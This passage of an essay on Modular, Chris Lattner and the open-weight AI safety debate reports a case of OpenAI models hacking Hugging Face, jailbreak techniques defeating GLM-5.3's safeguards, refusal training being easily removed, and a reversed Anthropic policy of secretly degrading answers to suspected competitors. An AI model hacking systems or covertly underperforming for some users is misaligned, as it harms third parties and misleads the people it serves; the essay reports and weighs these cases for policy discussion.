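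NAND Research's *Modular ModCon 2026* (2026) reached a similar view. The analyst firm, which discloses that it works with many technology companies, praised Qualcomm for opening the software when many had feared a "walled-garden". But it pointed out that other chipmakers have not had time to test Qualcomm's neutrality, and that Modular has little record of production use beyond showcase customers.

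Some developers doubt the whole project, which challenges Lattner's assumption that developers want what he is offering. The evidence is a few remarks on one site, Tsai's blog, where one commenter asked whether the world needs more AI applications and another complained that Swift still feels like an academic experiment.

Modular's main answer to the neutrality problem is a planned alliance of chipmakers, model developers, cloud companies and data-centre operators. Members would help adapt MAX to their own products and shape the platform's future development. In October the company said it would launch the alliance "in the next few months".

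The difficult question is how much power members will get. Letting rivals vote on the design could turn the alliance into the kind of committee that Lattner blames for OpenCL's failure, but if they can only advise, they will still depend on Qualcomm's goodwill. The UXL Foundation, an industry group that now runs oneAPI, has chosen shared control. NAND Research thinks Modular can move faster because it has not shared control.

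### How Modular profits from open-weight models

Modular earns money by running models for other companies. Its cloud service, which became generally available in August 2026, hosts popular open-weight models. Customers can pay per token (a small chunk of text that a model reads or writes) or reserve their own machines. By June, Modular was serving recent models such as MiniMax M3, GLM 5.2 and Kimi 2.7 (Modular, 2026).

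This business depends on models that Modular has permission to run. If a customer chooses one of OpenAI's closed models, Modular normally earns nothing. Any company with the right chips can host an open-weight model, subject to the model's licence, so hosts compete on speed and price. Modular's software is meant to give it an advantage on both. Modular has also made its service compatible with OpenAI's programming interface, so customers can switch without rewriting much of their code.

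MiniMax, which developed M3, is a major customer that pays Modular to run the model for MiniMax's own users, at billions of tokens per minute. Qualcomm also stands to gain, since companies that host models need chips to run them.

Modular therefore has a financial reason to promote open-weight models, whatever their other merits. But it doesn't need the weights to be public, because it also sells its software to companies with proprietary models.

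## Lattner's case and the debate on open-weight safety

Lattner has said little in public about whether releasing powerful AI models is safe. The closest statements are from 2023, when he discussed AI's dangers in an interview and his co-founder, Tim Davis, published a long post on regulation.

### The record from 2023

On his podcast in June 2023, Lex Fridman asked Lattner about people like Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who warns that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Lattner said he had thought a lot about the dangers, from lost jobs to "Skynet", the murderous AI of the *Terminator* films. He did not expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do roughly anything a person can, within the next year. He thought later GPT models would be huge leaps, but that the cost of running them might slow progress. He said he spent no time worrying about an AI takeover because he would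 be dead if it happened.

Lattner gave more thought to how slowly people adapt. The industry had promised self-driving cars by 2020, and he expected other uses of AI to take longer than people hoped or feared.

A few minutes later he raised a different concern, that very few people in the world can train a model if doing so costs $100 million or even $100 billion. He wanted simpler tools so that many more people could take part, and gave the example of radiology, where building an AI system takes expertise in both medicine and AI. He did not discuss whether developers should release their weights.

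That September, Davis (2023) made a much more detailed case in *AI Regulation*, a post on Modular's blog. He thanked Lattner and others for reviewing it, but that doesn't mean they agreed with everything in it.

Davis thought AGI was far off, barring some "incredible change in physics, energy, and computing" or a new understanding of intelligence. He pointed out that radiologists still had their jobs. He argued that a model does little until it is part of a successful product that many people use.

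He therefore wanted governments to start with existing laws. The US has no single "Internet Act", and Davis credited much of the internet's success to a narrower law, Section 230, which protects online services from liability for what their users post. He thought the EU's planned AI Act was so broad that it could cover almost any method of prediction. In his view, laws should deal with the data that goes into AI systems and the products that come out, and leave individual researchers and developers alone.

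Davis also wanted to shield people who publish models. If a business built a recommendation system on an open-source model and one of its recommendations harmed a user, Davis argued, the model's developer should almost never be liable, "even if the model author knew the model was defective". Davis compared the model to open-source code, which programmers know comes "as is" and may have bugs, and said the business should have tested it first.

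This is reasonable in Davis's example, because the business chose the model and could have tested it. It works badly if a criminal downloads the model, because the criminal has no interest in making it safe and the victim never agreed to an "as is" licence. The shield also conflicts with Davis's proposal that AI companies should have a duty of care to identify and reduce harm. A developer who releases a model knowing that it has a dangerous defect has surely failed in that duty. A shield that covered only unknown defects would avoid this conflict and still protect most researchers.

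A July 2026 case shows why liability matters. OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, which could then ask OpenAI for a $100 million settlement. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, sees this as an advantage of closed models because the victim has someone to turn to. If an anonymous attacker had used an open-weight model, and Davis's shield had been law, Hugging Face might have had nobody to pursue.

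### What Lattner has said since

Lattner does not appear to have said since then whether developers should release the weights of powerful models. He had a chance to in April 2026, when the host of the Refactoring Podcast said that open source was lagging behind and asked whether AI would become a commodity, like electricity, or remain a race among a few labs. Lattner said he worried about consolidation and hoped AI would become an ordinary programming tool.

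In the same interview he called open source "the better way to do software" and said that companies relying on proprietary code were 20 years out of date. Both remarks were about software, and Modular's own compiler was still closed at the time.

Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (24 July 2026) urged US policymakers not to restrict open-weight models prematurely. More than 270 organisations had signed by 3 August, including Nvidia, AMD, Google and OpenAI. Neither Modular nor Qualcomm was among them, though this doesn't show that either disagrees with the letter.

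### Dangerous abilities came before general AI

Davis's prediction about AGI looks much weaker than it did in 2023. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that Anthropic was producing 80% of its code with its own AI tool, and that OpenAI had used a model to cut the cost of serving its models by 20%. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from China, had designed a chip to run a small AI model. Davis had dismissed fears about automated AI development as "hysteria", but on 28 July, 1,324 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support work on ways to slow it deliberately.

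In April 2026, Lattner was more reserved about AI's abilities. He was impressed that a team of AI agents had written a working C compiler with almost no human input, but he saw nothing new in it because the model had learned from many existing compilers. AI was making his own work only 10–15% faster, though he said less experienced programmers gained more.

Davis's case for leaving developers alone requires all seriously dangerous abilities to be far off. People can reasonably disagree about how close AGI is, but some dangerous abilities have already arrived. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, describe Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced that April, as the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish by itself. Anthropic gave access only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more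 than 10,000 weaknesses in critical software. In August the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which also has strong cyber capabilities and which anyone can download.

Davis's point about products doesn't help much here either. Hospitals need AI systems that work nearly every time, which is a good reason to expect slow change in medicine, but an attacker can try many times and may need to succeed only once.

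### How far behind open-weight models are

Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best closed models on 3 December 2026. Kimi scored 337 on an index of AI capabilities, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

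These figures change daily. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the gap grew by a day every day after that. Raschka also counts only models the public can use, so open-weight models are probably further behind the best models inside the labs.

The overall gap does not seem to be closing steadily. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, closer than Kimi is now. *Open-weight models*, a page of findings from the research group Epoch AI, gives an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months for early 2026.

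Open-weight models are further behind in cybersecurity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, October 2026), Barry found that the best of them, GLM-5.3, performed about as well as the leading closed models had six to seven months earlier.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested earlier models that summer. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it. AISI also tested models on a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in that test as a closed model nearly seven months older. The simulated network had no active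 defenders, so a well-protected real one would be harder to attack.

AISI regards the gap as time to prepare. Defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers get an open-weight model of similar ability. A gap of a few months helps only organisations that can make repairs that quickly.

### Why a release is hard to undo

The company behind a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, improve its safeguards and withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, it permanently loses these options, because people can copy the model and run it on private machines that nobody monitors. The developer can still train the model to refuse harmful requests before release, but AISI warns that anyone with the weights can often easily undo that training.

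Z.ai's models had weak safeguards to begin with. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the safety nonprofit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 cyberattack tasks and potentially dangerous biology tasks, and the model refused none of them. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but SaferAI's result also suggests that Z.ai's safeguards are weak.

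Z.ai could have trained its models to refuse more requests. That would stop casual misuse, but not someone with the skill to retrain the model or anyone who downloaded the retrained version.

The companies that signed the July letter accept that developers lose control of weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they think the benefits are worth it. One of those benefits comes from the loss of control itself. A university that builds its research on a downloaded model knows that the developer can't change the model or take it away. A developer can't give the university that guarantee and also keep the power to recall a dangerous model.

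### Marginal risk

Supporters of open weights often argue that critics should look at marginal risk, the danger that releasing a model adds to what people could already do. For example, when Amazon released Ergo on 1 December 2026, anyone could already download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had a higher overall score. Ergo therefore probably gave attackers little that they didn't have, unless it is unusually good at something dangerous that the overall score doesn't reflect.

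In June, Uren (2026) applied similar reasoning to cybersecurity in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. The cyber agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) had just urged organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Uren agreed with the agencies that it was too late to keep AI's offensive abilities away from malicious people.

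The argument is much weaker for a model that goes beyond what is already available, as GLM-5.3 did in August. According to Fasano and colleagues, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also judged it the most capable open-weight model for cyber work. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes a test of GLM-5.3 on security fixes that the maker of a popular web browser had published but not yet delivered to users. The model used the fixes to work out how to attack browsers that hadn't received them, with about $1,000 of computing power.

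Working out the marginal risk requires comparing this with the cost of the same attack without GLM-5.3. The attacker might hire an expert or try to trick a closed model into helping. Experts are scarce, and Anthropic's tests suggest that simple tricks often fail against its models, so GLM-5.3 probably made such attacks easier. Browser makers can reduce the danger by delivering fixes faster, which would also protect users from attackers who don't use AI.

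Small marginal risks can add up, too. If ten developers each release a model slightly more capable than the last, each can truthfully say that its own release added little risk. Together, they may have given attackers an ability that nobody would have released in one step. Policymakers need to look at the whole series as well as the latest model.

The evidence on cyberattacks may not apply to other dangers. AISI says its results can't be used to judge other abilities. Companies can often fix software within days, but developing and distributing a vaccine takes far longer, so a small increase in the ability to make biological weapons could matter much more.

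### Outside scrutiny

The companies behind the July letter argue that openness can make AI safer because closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, while open weights let many researchers find problems and develop safeguards. AISI, which takes the risks seriously, agrees that some safety research requires access to weights, and does some of that research itself.

The signatories compare this with open-source software, where public scrutiny has often improved security. Meredith Whittaker rejects the comparison in an interview published by the AI Now Institute (2026). She says the benefits of open-source software "do not cleanly map on to AI", though she accepts that being able to reuse a model can be helpful.

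Open-weight models differ from open-source software in at least two important ways. A programmer who finds a bug in open-source code can usually read the faulty lines and correct them, but a model's weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read that way. Many programs also update themselves, whereas releasing a safer version of a model doesn't change the old copies that attackers have kept.

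Researchers can learn more from a model such as OLMo, from the research institute Ai2, because they can search its published training data for the source of a bad behaviour. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM, the most capable downloadable models, as open-weight only, so outsiders cannot study them as thoroughly.

Open weights also help defenders who can't get access to the best closed models. Anthropic chose who could use Mythos Preview, and a volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program might not have been chosen. Open-weight models are often cheaper too, for attackers as well as defenders. AISI estimated that a long run on its simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 for the closed models it matched most closely.

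### Concentrated control

The argument closest to Lattner's concern is that closed models give a few companies too much power. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. But he objects to a handful of companies deciding who can work with the best models and what research those people can do. His example is an Anthropic policy under which its product could secretly give worse answers to users who seemed to be training a competing AI. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism, but Konwinski thinks the company should never have assumed the decision was its to make.

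Open weights only partly solve this problem, because someone still has to pay to train the next model. Artzi points out that volunteers can build open-source software with little more than their time, while training a model also takes expensive hardware and energy. He suspects Chinese industrial policy is responsible for much of the current supply of open-weight models. If so, companies that build on them depend on Chinese government decisions for future versions, although they can keep the models they already have.

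Konwinski proposes a shared research organisation with public and philanthropic money, access to the best models and enough computing power to do advanced work. He says he does not want "openness at all costs". The organisation would address the training costs that Lattner raised in 2023 more directly than open weights or better compilers would.

Both sides have money at stake. Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, notes that open models threaten the valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic, while Nvidia benefits when many companies train and run models. Modular also has an interest because it earns money by hosting open-weight models.

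The two sides are also closer than they sometimes sound. Willison reports that Anthropic did not sign the July letter, but that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. OpenAI, which keeps its best models closed, did sign. The practical question is when a particular model becomes too dangerous to release. The danger of concentrated power is a good reason to want strong open-weight models, but it doesn't require developers to release every new ability immediately. Delaying a release by several months would give defenders time to prepare, and the public would still get the model.

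### Why opening a compiler is different

The main objections to open weights don't apply directly to Mojo or MAX, because a compiler can't plan a cyberattack or explain how to make a weapon. If Modular had kept its compiler closed, GLM-5.3 would be just as capable and as easy to download.

But better software can make a dangerous model cheaper to run. If improved kernels doubled the speed of GLM-5.3 on the same chips, the $1,000 browser attack would cost about $500. Most criminals who can afford $500 can also afford $1,000, so this would probably not create many new attackers, though someone with a fixed budget could make twice as many attempts. Defenders using the model to look for weaknesses would save just as much.

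Software that works on many kinds of chip could also weaken export controls, one of the tools Davis suggested for regulating AI. If a government stops a company from buying Nvidia's chips, good software for other chips makes the ban less effective. Closed software that ran well on those other chips would have the same effect.

Both layers are involved when Modular hosts models for customers. By October 2026, Modular was offering GLM-5.3 on its cloud service. A host can monitor how customers use a model and ban those who misuse it, much as the owner of a closed model can. But a banned customer can download GLM-5.3 and run it elsewhere.

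Davis's liability shield covered software tools as well as models, and it is much easier to defend for tools. Someone who publishes a compiler can't know which models other people will run with it years later. A company that trains a model can test it for dangerous abilities before deciding whether to release the weights.
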